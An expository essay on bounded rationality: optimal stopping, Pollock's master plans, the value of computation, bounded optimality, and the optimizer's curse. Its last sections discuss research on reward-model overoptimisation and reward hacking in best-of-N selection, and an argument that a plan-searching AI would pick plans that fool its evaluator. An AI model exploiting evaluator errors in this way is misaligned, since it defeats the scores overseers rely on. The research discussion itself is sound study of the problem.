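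There may be no best plan even when the value has a ceiling. Suppose the wine is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) after *n* years. Waiting longer always makes it more valuable, but no plan reaches 1, the *supremum*, which is the smallest number that no plan's value exceeds. When the wine is worth *n*, its value has no ceiling, but here the owner can get as close to 1 as she likes. Waiting 99 years, for example, gives her 0.99.

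The risk of death may restore a best date. If she has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, a plan to open the bottle after *n* years is worth *n* × 0.9^*n*. This value is highest, at about 3.49, after either nine or ten years. There is a best date only because the risk of death eventually outweighs the improvement in the wine. If the wine doubled in value every year, each year of waiting would multiply its expected value by 1.8, and there would be no best date. Pollock's worry about late-life goals concerns cases like this.

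An agent with finitely many actions, finitely many possible observations and a fixed last step has finitely many policies, so one of them must be best. AIXI has a best policy for this reason, although nothing can compute it. Without a last step, there is still a best policy if rewards stay within fixed limits and are discounted by a constant factor at each step.

An agent with finitely many actions can always pick one that keeps the supremum within reach. If the wine's owner follows this rule, she waits forever and drinks nothing, because waiting always keeps the supremum within reach. Discounting makes the rule safe, because what happens beyond the effective horizon can hardly change the total.

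Whether there is a best universal plan depends on the criterion and the horizon. If an agent cares about the distant future without discounting it, its designer can't assume that a best plan exists. Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, says that an agent with no best option has a good excuse for not maximising and is not irrational. That seems right, since nobody can blame the owner for missing a maximum that doesn't exist, but it doesn't settle when she should open the bottle.

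### Options nobody has thought of

A best plan may exist but not be on the agent's list. The perfectly rational agent of economics never has this problem because theorists imagine it with complete information about its options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains. Some planning programs are built on the similar assumption that anything not on their list of facts doesn't exist. Pollock complains that he couldn't use one to plan a kitten adoption unless he knew about every kitten in the world.

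Savage's remedy for a missing option was to add it to the list, which works only after somebody has noticed it. The truck driver may settle on a single trip because she hasn't thought of making two. Her calculation is correct, and $1,500 is the highest figure in it, but it leaves out the $1,800 for two trips. She could assign some probability to there being a better idea, but that would only give her a reason to keep thinking, without telling her what the idea is.

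Unlike in the wine example, the driver does have a best plan. She might even find it, but she can't tell from her own list whether the list is complete. Pollock adds that an agent capable of fairly rich logical reasoning will never finish reasoning or exhaust the possibilities. The agent has to act on the best plan it has found so far.

### Improving a master plan

Pollock's own proposal, *locally global planning*, starts from there. The agent merges all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a single *master plan*. This is far smaller than a universal plan. Thirty local plans of ten steps each make a master plan with 300 instructions, and it has nothing to say about situations that none of the thirty mention. The agent judges any proposed change *C* by what it would do to the expected value (EV) of the master plan *M*:

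$$\text{MEV}(C, M) = \text{EV}(M \,\Delta\, C) - \text{EV}(M)$$

Here *M* Δ *C* is the master plan after the change, and MEV stands for *marginal expected value*. It is rational to make the change if and only if the result is positive. The agent begins with an empty master plan and keeps looking for changes that would improve it, making each one it finds. In *Plans And Decisions*, Pollock (2005) calls this "a non-terminating process without a precise target".

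The office robot can now act even though still better plans exist. Delivering to office 1 raises the value of an empty master plan from 0 to 10, so the robot adopts it, and adding recharging then raises the value to 15. This differs from accepting any plan that is good enough and then stopping the search. Pollock's agent accepts any plan that is better than doing nothing, but keeps it only until it finds an improvement.

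The truck case is harder. Suppose the driver's master plan is to take both loads together, for $1,500. If she replaces that trip with one for the gold alone or the silver alone, the value drops to $900. She gains only if she replaces the combined trip with both separate trips at once, so Pollock allows a single change to include several additions and deletions. But the number of such packages doubles with each additional local plan. An agent with 300 local plans could combine them in 2^300 ways, and Pollock agrees that it can't go through them all. The agent can use the formula to check whether a package is an improvement, but not to decide which packages to try.

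Pollock's suggestions for finding them are tentative. The agent should work backwards from its goals to make rough local plans. It should then assume that a new plan will add its own expected value to the master plan unless there is reason to think otherwise. Usually there isn't, but plans can clash, as when somebody who plans to eat vanilla ice cream also plans to eat a dill pickle just before it. When the agent finds such a clash, it tries to repair the plans, perhaps by changing their order, before it considers giving one up. This approach depends on clashes being fairly rare and fairly easy to detect, and Pollock says it remains to be seen whether a program could detect them efficiently.

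The master plan itself is also hard to value, because it leaves most of the future open and its worth depends on how the agent will fill in the rest.

In his review of Pollock's *Thinking about Acting* (2006), Morton suggests that an agent that takes its own limits into account may end up with more to think about than one that ignores them. On Pollock's account, someone choosing a paperback at an airport would apparently have to treat each book as part of a structured plan and compare the plans against an outline of a large part of their life. Morton admits that this is a little unfair, since Pollock argues that the burden is manageable and lets the outline stay vague. His more serious complaint is that Pollock calculates carefully about small plans and loosely about the overall direction without showing that this is the best way to divide the effort, and Morton doubts that there is a best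 way. He also notes that people make slips, and that a routine that saves computation may be harder to follow correctly.

### What an intention settles

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks the main point of having plans is that they spare us some deliberation. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) apply this idea to the design of an artificial agent, where one major role of plans is to limit how much further practical reasoning the agent has to do. They hold that an agent can't consider every possibility ahead of time, even in a world where nothing changes except through its own actions. (The third author is Martha Pollack, not John Pollock.)

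Once the driver intends to make two trips, she stops asking whether to make one instead. She still has to settle smaller questions, such as which load to take first. She also has a reason to turn down another job that would need the truck that afternoon, without working out what the job would be worth.

Pollock objected that "best" only makes sense relative to a set of alternatives and that there is no suitable way to pick the set. Bratman's view supplies a way, because the agent's earlier decisions determine the set. If the robot has already decided to recharge at noon, it only has to choose between office 1 and office 2, and that choice has a best answer.

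The drawback is that the answer depends on the agent's history. A robot that had settled other things first would face different alternatives, and might end up better or worse off. Pollock's agent also leaves most of its master plan alone at any given time, but under his rule it must switch whenever it finds an improvement. Bratman's kind of agent will sometimes miss improvements because it has stopped looking for them. That can still be worthwhile, since looking takes time and the improvements may be small.

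### The best of the options in view

Weirich has replied to Pollock that we needn't give up optimising, because an agent can optimise among its salient options, roughly the ones that stand out to it when it decides. He thinks this has the advantages of locally global planning without some of its drawbacks. He would still like decision theory to adopt Pollock's idea of settling for improvements when optimising over everything is unrealistic.

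The office robot's case shows a drawback of Pollock's test, which accepts any change that improves the master plan. Suppose the robot's master plan is to go to office 1, worth 10, and it notices two possible changes. It could add recharging, for a total of 15, or switch to office 2 and recharge, for 13. Both changes pass the test, but Weirich's agent has to take the 15. Pollock would want the same result, because he says elsewhere that the better of two additions is the one that adds more value. But then his agent is also optimising over the options it has noticed, which makes his proposal closer to Weirich's than it first appears.

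They differ more over what the full model is for. Weirich treats maximisation as physicists treat Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas at constant temperature. Physicists later let the temperature vary and get a more general law. Similarly, Weirich begins with agents who know everything and think without effort, then relaxes those conditions one at a time. As he does so, he stops requiring people to maximise when they can't identify the best option, or when the decision isn't important enough to justify the effort. So Pollock's complaint that the theory demands the impossible doesn't apply to Weirich. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* notes that many philosophers who theorise about ideal agents treat their results as final and never add realistic assumptions, but Weirich does add them.

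Weirich's reply deals with the extendability argument. A finite list of salient options always has a best member, and if recharging the battery occurs to the robot, it can consider combining that with either office. But the reply works only by changing the claim from one about the best of all plans to one about the best of the plans the agent happens to have in view, of which there may be only two.

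Nearly everything then depends on how options become salient, and maximisation plays no part in that. If the truck driver hasn't thought of making two trips, she can optimise perfectly and still overload the truck. The owner of the EverBetter Wine has a best option if she is considering only tonight, next Christmas and her sixtieth birthday, but that is because her list is short, and she will lose that option as her best if she starts to consider her sixty-first birthday too.

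## Can an agent optimise how much it thinks instead?

An agent that settles for the best of the options it knows about still has to decide when to stop looking for more, and how carefully to weigh the ones it has. The natural repair to the model is to have the agent maximise the benefit of a decision minus the value of the time and effort used to make it. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1968 that a chess program could use this trade-off to choose which lines of play to examine. He later used the term "Type II rationality" for making the trade-off perfectly, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014).

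### What a computation is worth

Suppose the angler has one fishing holiday this year. She expects to catch 10 fish at the north lake. She could instead try a river, where the expected catch is 14 fish with probability 0.2 and 7.75 otherwise. She could work out which from old logbooks she already owns, but it would take an evening.

If she doesn't read the logbooks, she expects 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 7.75 = 9 fish from the river, so she goes to the lake, where she expects 10. If she reads them, she will go to the river if they show it is better and to the lake otherwise, for an average of 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.8 fish. Reading therefore gains her 0.8 of a fish on average, so it is worthwhile only if she values the evening at less than that.

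In symbols, the value of a single computation *c* is

$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i^{\text{after } c}\big] - \max_i \mu_i^{\text{now}} - \text{cost}(c)$$

where μ*ᵢ* is the expected utility of option *i*, given what the agent has worked out so far. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a more general definition in 1991, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates. It counts the improvement the agent can expect if it performs *c* and then goes on computing as well as possible, minus the cost of all those computations. When nothing left to compute has a positive value, the agent stops and takes the option that looks best.

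The whole gain comes from the chance that the logbooks will change the angler's mind. If the river could only turn out to be worth between 8 and 9.9 fish, she would go to the lake whatever she read. An option can be worth thinking about even when trying it would be a mistake. Go programs have often chosen which moves to simulate using rules that statisticians devised for choosing between slot machines, where every trial of a bad machine loses money. Hay and colleagues point out that these rules steer a program away from moves that look poor, although simulating a poor move usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one.

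The one-step formula can also make an agent stop too early. Suppose the logbooks were in code and the key were in a separate notebook. Reading either one alone would gain the angler nothing, so by the formula she should not start, even though reading both might lose her half a fish and gain her 0.8. Hay and colleagues prove that the formula never makes an agent stop too late, because whenever another computation is worthwhile by the formula, the ideal thinker would perform one too.

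Even the ideal thinker sometimes spends more on a decision than the decision is worth. Take a prize of $100 and two ways of trying for it. One succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, with even odds on which, and the agent can simulate it for 50 cents a go. At that price the best policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two. Knowing the truth outright would be worth $8.33, or about 16 simulations. But each pair of simulations has a four in nine chance of cancelling out, so about once in 660 such decisions the agent is still level after 16. It should then pay for a seventeenth, because its choice looks exactly as it did at the start and the money already spent is gone either way. (The set-up comes from Hay and colleagues, who also prove that the *average* cost of ideal thinking never exceeds the value of perfect knowledge.)

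### Deciding how to decide

To find out whether the logbooks were worth reading, the angler had to know the odds and do a sum. If that took effort worth 0.4 of a fish, she ends up with 10.8 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 9.9 fish on average, which is less than if she had driven to the lake without thinking. Perhaps she should first have worked out whether the sum was worth doing, but that would have taken effort too.

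The economist John Conlisk set out this regress in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996). He writes *P* for the original problem and *F* for the operation of adding the cost of deliberating about it. *F*(*P*) is the problem of how much thought to give to *P*, *F*²(*P*) is the problem of how much thought to give to *F*(*P*), and so on without end. Savage had already suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as an act to be decided on would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

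Conlisk also asks why anyone who can't solve *P* should be able to solve *F*(*P*), which is often more complicated. The angler's case is unusually simple because she has only one computation to consider. If she could choose among ten, each with a yes-or-no result, each would be either not yet run or finished with a yes or a no. That makes 3^10 = 59,049 possible states of knowledge. To choose between a lake and a river, an ideal thinker would need to know what to do in every one of those states it might reach.

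He advises economists to include *F*(*P*) and ignore the rest. This "optimal imperfection", a phrase he takes from William Baumol and Richard Quandt, at least puts the cost of thinking into the model. He admits that it may be only a convenient compromise, and agrees with the economist Leif Johansen that somebody must eventually decide "on intuitive grounds".

Conlisk found only three papers that discuss the regress in any detail. In one of them, Smith (1991) asks in the subtitle of *Deciding How to Decide* whether there is a regress problem at all. The question is fair, since people plainly do stop thinking and act. The regress shows only that whatever made them stop was not itself the result of a complete calculation of when to stop. This is a difficulty only for a theory meant to explain everything by maximisation.

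The other two papers try to deal with the whole series at once. *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* (Mongin and Walliser, 1988) describes the agent's real problem as the limit of all the levels. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) reports that Philippe Mongin's later work on this approach found a solution only if the agent's deliberation leads to the same action whatever the world is like. Such an agent ignores its evidence and might as well not deliberate.

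### When the regress closes

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), Barton Lipman reaches a more hopeful conclusion. He imagines a choice between $100 and a bet that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number, so he has all the facts, but he doesn't know what they imply. Lipman treats this like any other uncertainty and lets the agent give some probability to each answer, even though one of them is logically impossible.

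Lipman then enlarges the list of options step by step. The agent can take the money, take the bet, or do some calculation first. But the agent may not know how long a calculation will take or whether his calculator can handle it, and each way of finding out is another option. Lipman asks whether the list ever becomes complete, already containing every way of reducing the agent's doubts about anything on it. Mathematicians call such a list a *fixed point*.

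Adding a level for every whole number is usually not enough. A procedure that uses a computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end does not belong to any of the finite levels. It becomes available only when all of them are in place, and then it raises new doubts of its own. So Lipman continues the construction past infinity, using transfinite numbers, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. He proves that the list always closes eventually, provided there is some limit on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can draw on. It would close after finitely many levels only if the agent had no new doubts beyond some point, and Lipman thinks that is far too much to assume.

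Once the list is complete, Lipman's agent takes whatever seems best to him, since every doubt and every way of resolving it is already part of the problem. This doesn't help the agent much, because the economist, not the agent, builds the hierarchy, and the proof gives no method for constructing the final list. The agent's impressions of his options also come from outside the theory and may be badly wrong. But Lipman has shown that economists can describe people as optimising over ways of thinking without contradicting themselves.

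Thorstad doubts that anyone needs to solve all the levels together. He treats how to act, how to think about acting, and how to manage one's thinking as separate problems, each with its own best answer. If the angler values her evening as much as a fish, she is right not to read the logbooks, even if they would have shown that the river was the better choice. On most views, people face only the first few of these problems because they cannot deliberate at higher levels, and doing nothing is probably best at the twelfth level.

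I find this persuasive as an account of how to judge people, but it leaves open what actually stops them.

Thorstad points to feelings that arise as people think, such as doubt, which they can act on without analysing them. The philosopher Jon Elster suggested stopping at some level by settling for a good enough result, but Thorstad replies that choosing what counts as good enough can itself take deliberation.

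### The best program for a given machine

A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move in every position and lose its games on time. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, concluded that theorists had been maximising over the wrong things. Programs generate both actions and computations, and a designer can choose only the program. They call an agent *bounded-optimal* if it runs

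$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here *M* is the machine, ℒ*_M* is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is a range of environments with a probability for each. *V* is the expected utility of what happens when *M* runs program *l* in those environments. *V* already includes the consequences of slow thinking, such as a lost game, so slow thinking needs no separate penalty.

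A machine with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Since the number is finite, one of them must be best, and the machine can run it. Even the owner of the EverBetter Wine would have a best program, one that waits as long as the memory allows and then opens the bottle. Russell and Subramanian do not identify the program that plays the best chess.

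They instead solve a smaller problem, in which a machine reads handwritten postcodes and sends each letter to a bin. The machine uses neural networks, and those that take longer to run are more accurate. Letters arrive at irregular intervals. When the next one arrives, the machine must act on the answer from the most accurate network that has finished, or reject the current letter if none has.

Suppose a quick network takes two seconds and is right 40 per cent of the time, while a slow one takes five seconds and is right 70 per cent of the time. The next letter is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds. The quick network alone sorts 32 per cent of letters correctly and the slow one alone 35 per cent. Running the quick one and then the slow one sorts 41 per cent correctly, because the machine can usually use the quick network's answer if the next letter comes before the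 slow one finishes.

Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine with 40 networks to choose from. The machine did best at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the optimal sequence of networks beat the best single network by about 7 per cent on the same hardware. Forty networks give 2^40 sequences worth considering, about a trillion, but Russell and Subramanian find the best one by building up a table of partial sequences, much as the angler worked backwards from her last day.

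For larger problems, exact bounded optimality is probably too much to ask, since a small change in the machine could change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define an *asymptotic* version. A program *l* meets it if there are numbers *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every rival program *l′* and every *n* greater than *n*₀,

$$V^{*}(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \geq V^{*}(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

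*V** is a program's worst result in environments of complexity *n*, and *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster. In complex enough environments, the program would do at least as well as any other program if it had the faster machine. The definition doesn't limit *k*, so meeting it means little unless *k* is fairly small.

This is sometimes possible. Suppose a designer has the best program for each fixed deadline but doesn't know which deadline the agent will face. The agent can run the program for a one-second deadline, then those for two, four and eight seconds, and so on. By the time it finishes a program designed for at least *t* seconds, it has used a total of less than 4*t* seconds. On a machine four times as fast, the agent therefore does at least as well as it would have on the original machine if the designer had known the deadline.

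### Do people think the right amount?

Psychologists have applied a similar idea to the human mind. In *resource-rational analysis*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have done much to develop, researchers work out the best way to think with limited time and computing power, then check whether people think that way. They aim to explain some apparent errors as the result of a reasonable trade-off between accuracy and effort.

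One such error appears in an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65.

On the resource-rational account, people start from the number in front of them, adjust it in steps, and stop when another step would probably improve the estimate too little to justify the extra thinking. Suppose unlimited thought would lead them to 35, each round of thinking halves the remaining distance, and a round is worthwhile only if it removes at least five points of error. If they start from 10, the first two rounds remove 12.5 and 6.25 points. A third would remove only about three, so they stop at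 about 29. If they start from 65, they stop at 42.5.

The main weakness of this method is that numbers like these are easy to choose to suit the data. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) note in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that for any policy, someone can devise an objective that the policy optimises. Conlisk makes a similar complaint about economists: "Where the empirical arrow falls, there we paint the utility bullseye." A better test is to change the costs and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Higher stakes should lead people to adjust further, but Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the anchoring effect. A defender could reply that people who know little about the United Nations can't expect to gain much from thinking more, but that claim would need separate evidence.

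Even a mind that spends its effort well will make mistakes. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, though the answer is 5. Thorstad argues that checking every quick answer would waste much effort, so a mind that manages its thinking well will let some wrong ones through. He adds that this doesn't make the 10-cent answer any less irrational.

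### Who does the maximising?

Bounded optimality replaces a search for the best plan with a search for the best program. This still requires an argmax, but the agent doesn't compute it. Russell and Subramanian describe the utility function as external to the agent. It states the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. A critic can therefore object that the theory only provides a way to evaluate agents from outside and gives them no guidance on what to do.

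Suppose **E** contains only Lipman's bet on that one 500-digit number. One tiny program takes the $100 and another takes the bet. Whichever makes the right choice is bounded-optimal, because it gets the best result without any thinking. But someone still has to do the arithmetic to find out which program that is. The standard makes more sense if **E** contains a vast range of numbers, because no program could store all the answers and the best one would have to do some computing. Even then, the standard doesn't help an agent decide what to do about a particular number.

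So the objection succeeds against bounded optimality as a procedure for agents. It is much weaker against bounded optimality as a goal for designers, who can search once and use the result many times. At six letters a minute, a sorting machine handles more than three million letters a year, so even months spent on its program would add very little work per letter. But designers have limited time too. Russell and Subramanian could prove which sequence of their networks was best, but the proof didn't show how long they should spend looking for better networks, so designers face the same regress.

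Evolution avoids the regress because it doesn't deliberate. But it only favours variants that did better than the others that existed at the time, in environments that may since have changed, so an animal's sense of when to stop thinking may be good without being the best possible.

An agent might also learn from experience how much to think. Russell and Subramanian show this can work for the mail sorter. If each learned network is within 2 percentage points of the best of its kind, and each estimate of a network's accuracy is within 1 point, the program falls at most 4 points short of the best one. They assume that the letters keep coming from the same source. Conlisk thinks such conditions are fragile in economic life, because the right amount of thought must stay the same across problems long enough for people to find it.

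## What happens when the evaluation of plans contains errors?

The mail sorter could learn which networks to run because its estimates were never more than a point off. Errors that small are fairly harmless for any agent that picks the plan it scores highest. If every score is within one point of the truth, the chosen plan is at most two points worse than the best one, because at worst the agent overrates the chosen plan by a point and underrates the best plan by a point. This limit holds however many plans the agent compares.

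Few evaluators come with such a guarantee. Most are about right most of the time and badly wrong now and then, and with an evaluator like that, the number of plans the agent compares matters a great deal. An extra plan can do harm because the agent can ignore it only if it looks worse than the others. If a bad plan gets a high enough score by mistake, the agent will choose it over a good one.

### The winner is usually overrated

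Suppose the angler is choosing between three equally good lakes. Her estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of one fish. If she goes to the lake with the highest estimate, she will catch on average 0.85 fewer fish than she expected. With 30 equally good lakes, the shortfall would be about two fish. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Choosing the highest estimate creates a bias even though each estimate is unbiased, because an estimate is more likely to be the highest if its error happens to be positive.

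Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. In a correction to their paper (Smith and Winkler 2007), they report that a mistake in their simulation had made the disappointment look too small. If each of three lakes is better than the next by one fish, the angler finds the best lake 73 per cent of the time, but she is still disappointed by 0.54 of a fish on average, not 0.22 as they originally reported.

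Disappointment isn't the same as loss, however. To see what an agent gains from searching, let every plan have a true value *v* and an error *e*, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The agent sees only the score, *v* + *e*. Since the two parts have the same distribution, each makes up half of the score on average. The score has a standard deviation of √2, so if *m*ₙ is the average of the largest of *n* standard normal draws, the winner's score averages √2 × *m*ₙ, and

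$$\mathbb{E}[v_{\text{winner}}] = \mathbb{E}[e_{\text{winner}}] = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The value of *m*ₙ is 1.54 for 10 plans, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The winning plan's true value therefore averages 1.1, 1.8 and 2.3, and the error in its estimate averages the same amounts. With 1,000 plans, the agent expects 4.6 and gets 2.3 on average, so it is more disappointed than it would be with 10 plans, but it also gets a better plan.

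### A rare, large error

Now suppose that one plan in 10,000, at random, has an extra error of +100. Perhaps somebody typed a number into the wrong column.

| Plans compared | Winner's average true value, normal errors only | Winner's average true value, with the rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 30,000 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

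With 1,000 plans, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the list contains a faulty one. If it contains exactly one, the agent chooses that plan because it scores around 100, but its true value averages zero because the fault is unrelated to how good the plan is. With 10,000 plans, the chance of at least one fault is 63 per cent, and the agent does no better on average than if it had evaluated only ten.

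The recovery at the bottom of the table occurs because a list of a million plans contains about 100 faulty ones, all with the same 100-point bonus. The agent therefore picks among them by value and ordinary error, and does as well as it would with 100 sound plans. A fault of one fixed size wastes most of the search, but not all of it. Search becomes worthless if longer lists keep containing bigger errors.

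Whether there are depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rare as they get larger. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve would. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, look at what happens when an agent accepts only plans that score above some threshold and then keeps raising the threshold. They assume that errors are independent of true values. If the errors are heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than the values, the average true value of the accepted plans eventually falls back to that of a plan picked at random. If the errors have light enough tails and there is no ceiling on true value, the average true value grows without limit. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.)

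A plan can score 10 because its true value is high, because the evaluation overestimates it, or both. If value and error are both standard normal, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from five points of each as from ten points of error alone, so a high score is good evidence of a high value. But suppose the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*³. An error above 10 then occurs once in 1,000 plans, while a true value above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million, so a high score is probably mostly error. Plans that score above 10 have an average true value of only about 0.3, and those that score above 100 average about 0.03, so past a certain point, being more selective makes the agent worse off.

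### Allowing for the errors

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence about a plan's value and to combine it with what the agent believed beforehand, using Bayes' rule. If true values are normal with mean μ and variance σᵥ², and errors are normal with mean zero and variance σₑ², the corrected estimate for a plan with score *s* is

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid s] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(s - \mu)$$

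In the standard normal case, this correction halves every score. The top score among 1,000 plans falls from 4.6 to 2.3, which is the value the agent will get on average. When every score is equally noisy, the correction doesn't change the ranking, so the agent picks the same plan as before but no longer expects too much of it.

Errors can change which option an agent chooses when some scores are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of how many coins it holds. The first label is exact and reads 50. Each of the other nine is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The highest of these reads 60, but all nine boxes hold 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

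One can work this out without opening a box. The nine labels vary only slightly more than they would from the dice alone, which suggests that the boxes hardly differ. The labels average 48.6, and applying the formula with variances estimated from them lowers the 60 to about 49, just below the sure 50. Estimating the prior partly from the options themselves is a simple case of *hierarchical* modelling. Smith and Winkler used it, and so did a statistician whose paper appeared a year later and who recalls the overlap in the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026).

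How well Bayesian correction works depends on the prior. An agent that knew about the one-in-10,000 fault would realise that the fault had almost certainly caused any score near 100. It would subtract the 100, halve what remained, and usually choose a sound plan. An agent that believed all errors were standard normal would halve the 100, expect about 50, and take the faulty plan whenever there was one. Another commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* complains that it isn't obvious which prior to use, and Turner and Baker argue that a wide enough search will find flaws in the prior too. Both points seem right. The correction deals with the kinds of error an agent has anticipated, and an agent that examines more plans is more likely to encounter other kinds.

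### Picking the best of many answers

Machine-learning researchers can measure these effects because they often use one neural network to score the output of another. A *reward model* is a network trained on examples to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *best-of-N* selection, a language model generates *N* answers to the same question, and the selected answer is the one with the highest reward-model score. This is maximisation over a random sample of the possible answers.

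Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did the early measurements. Asking people to judge huge numbers of answers would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model stand in for the truth and called its scores "gold". They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the large one's preferences. As *N* grew, the gold score of the selected answer rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's own score for it kept climbing. The gold score followed a simple curve:

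$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \tfrac{N-1}{N}}$$

Here *d* measures how far selection shifts the answers away from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to *N* = 1,000, then checked that it also held for *N* up to 60,000. This extension is smaller than it appears, because 60 times as many answers raise *d* only from 2.4 to 3.2.

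If errors were normal and independent of quality, more selection would always have raised the gold score, as in the middle column of the table above. Because the score fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors of their reward models must break one of those assumptions.

Heavy tails are one candidate, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them in two reward models they tested. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts looked roughly normally distributed. Some kinds of heavy tail also have their most harmful effects only when *N* is enormous. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a class of moderately heavy tails, the best score among *N* answers grows no faster than a power of log *N*. A modest amount of selection therefore can't produce unlimited scores in these cases, but the proof doesn't show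 that the scores reflect real quality.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer an explanation that needs no heavy tails. They consider questions with right and wrong answers, and treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score are normally distributed. Right answers score higher on average by Δμ, but wrong answers vary more, with a standard deviation that is larger by Δσ. The best wrong answer then catches up at roughly

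$$n^{*} = e^{\frac{1}{2}\left(\Delta\mu/\Delta\sigma\right)^{2}}$$

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the best wrong score matches the best right score at about 3,000 answers. If it is 1.5, this takes only about seven, though the formula is rough for such small numbers. As the number of answers grows, the difference in spread comes to matter more than the difference in averages.

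Yano and colleagues examined which case is typical by scoring 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, mostly in mathematics and programming. Right answers had the higher average score in every setting they report, and wrong answers often had the wider spread of scores. With this combination, selection helps at first and then hurts. This failure arises because the size of the error depends on whether the answer is right, whereas the theorems of Kwa and colleagues assume that it doesn't. It also differs from the failure they describe because normal distributions have light tails.

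With the +100 fault, true value under best-of-*N* rises, falls and rises again as *N* grows. This contradicts a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) that true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, whatever the relation between score and quality. Capping the values to fit the theorem's conditions would barely change the figures, so the theorem is too strong as stated. Its conclusion does hold if average quality rises with the score up to some point and falls from there on. That may well be common, but a designer would have to check it before looking for a single peak and stopping there.

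Robots show the same mixture of gain and harm. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm generated up to 75 candidate movements at a time. A physics simulator predicted the result of each movement and scored it for progress and safety, and the arm carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers added errors to the predictions, for example by shifting the expected positions of objects by around ten centimetres. With these errors, going from one candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion over 60 tasks from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent. With accurate predictions it rose to 49.8 per cent, so the errors removed nearly half of the potential gain from searching.

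On some tasks, the robot did worse with more candidates. When it had to hand over a soda, its success rate fell from 50 per cent with five candidates to 10 per cent with 75. Each figure comes from only ten attempts, and Khattar and colleagues picked the task because it showed the effect. The overall result, which favours searching, is better evidence of what usually happens, but a designer who looked only at the average would miss the tasks on which the robot got worse.

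### Plans that fool the evaluator

In all these experiments, the list of options is a sample of things a trained system tends to do. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-*N* can return only an answer that the underlying model has produced, so its chance of finding a rare way to cheat depends on how often the model produces one. If that is once in a billion answers, about one in two million batches of 512 will contain one. An all-plans maximiser lacks this protection because it considers every plan, including those nobody would think of.

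Turner and Baker base their case against maximisation on this difference. They imagine an AI that is meant to make diamonds and chooses its actions by brute-force plan search. The search covers vastly more plans than anyone could have used to test the evaluator, and some will get enormous ratings for reasons that have nothing to do with making diamonds. If any of these outscores the best plan for actually making diamonds, the agent will carry it out.

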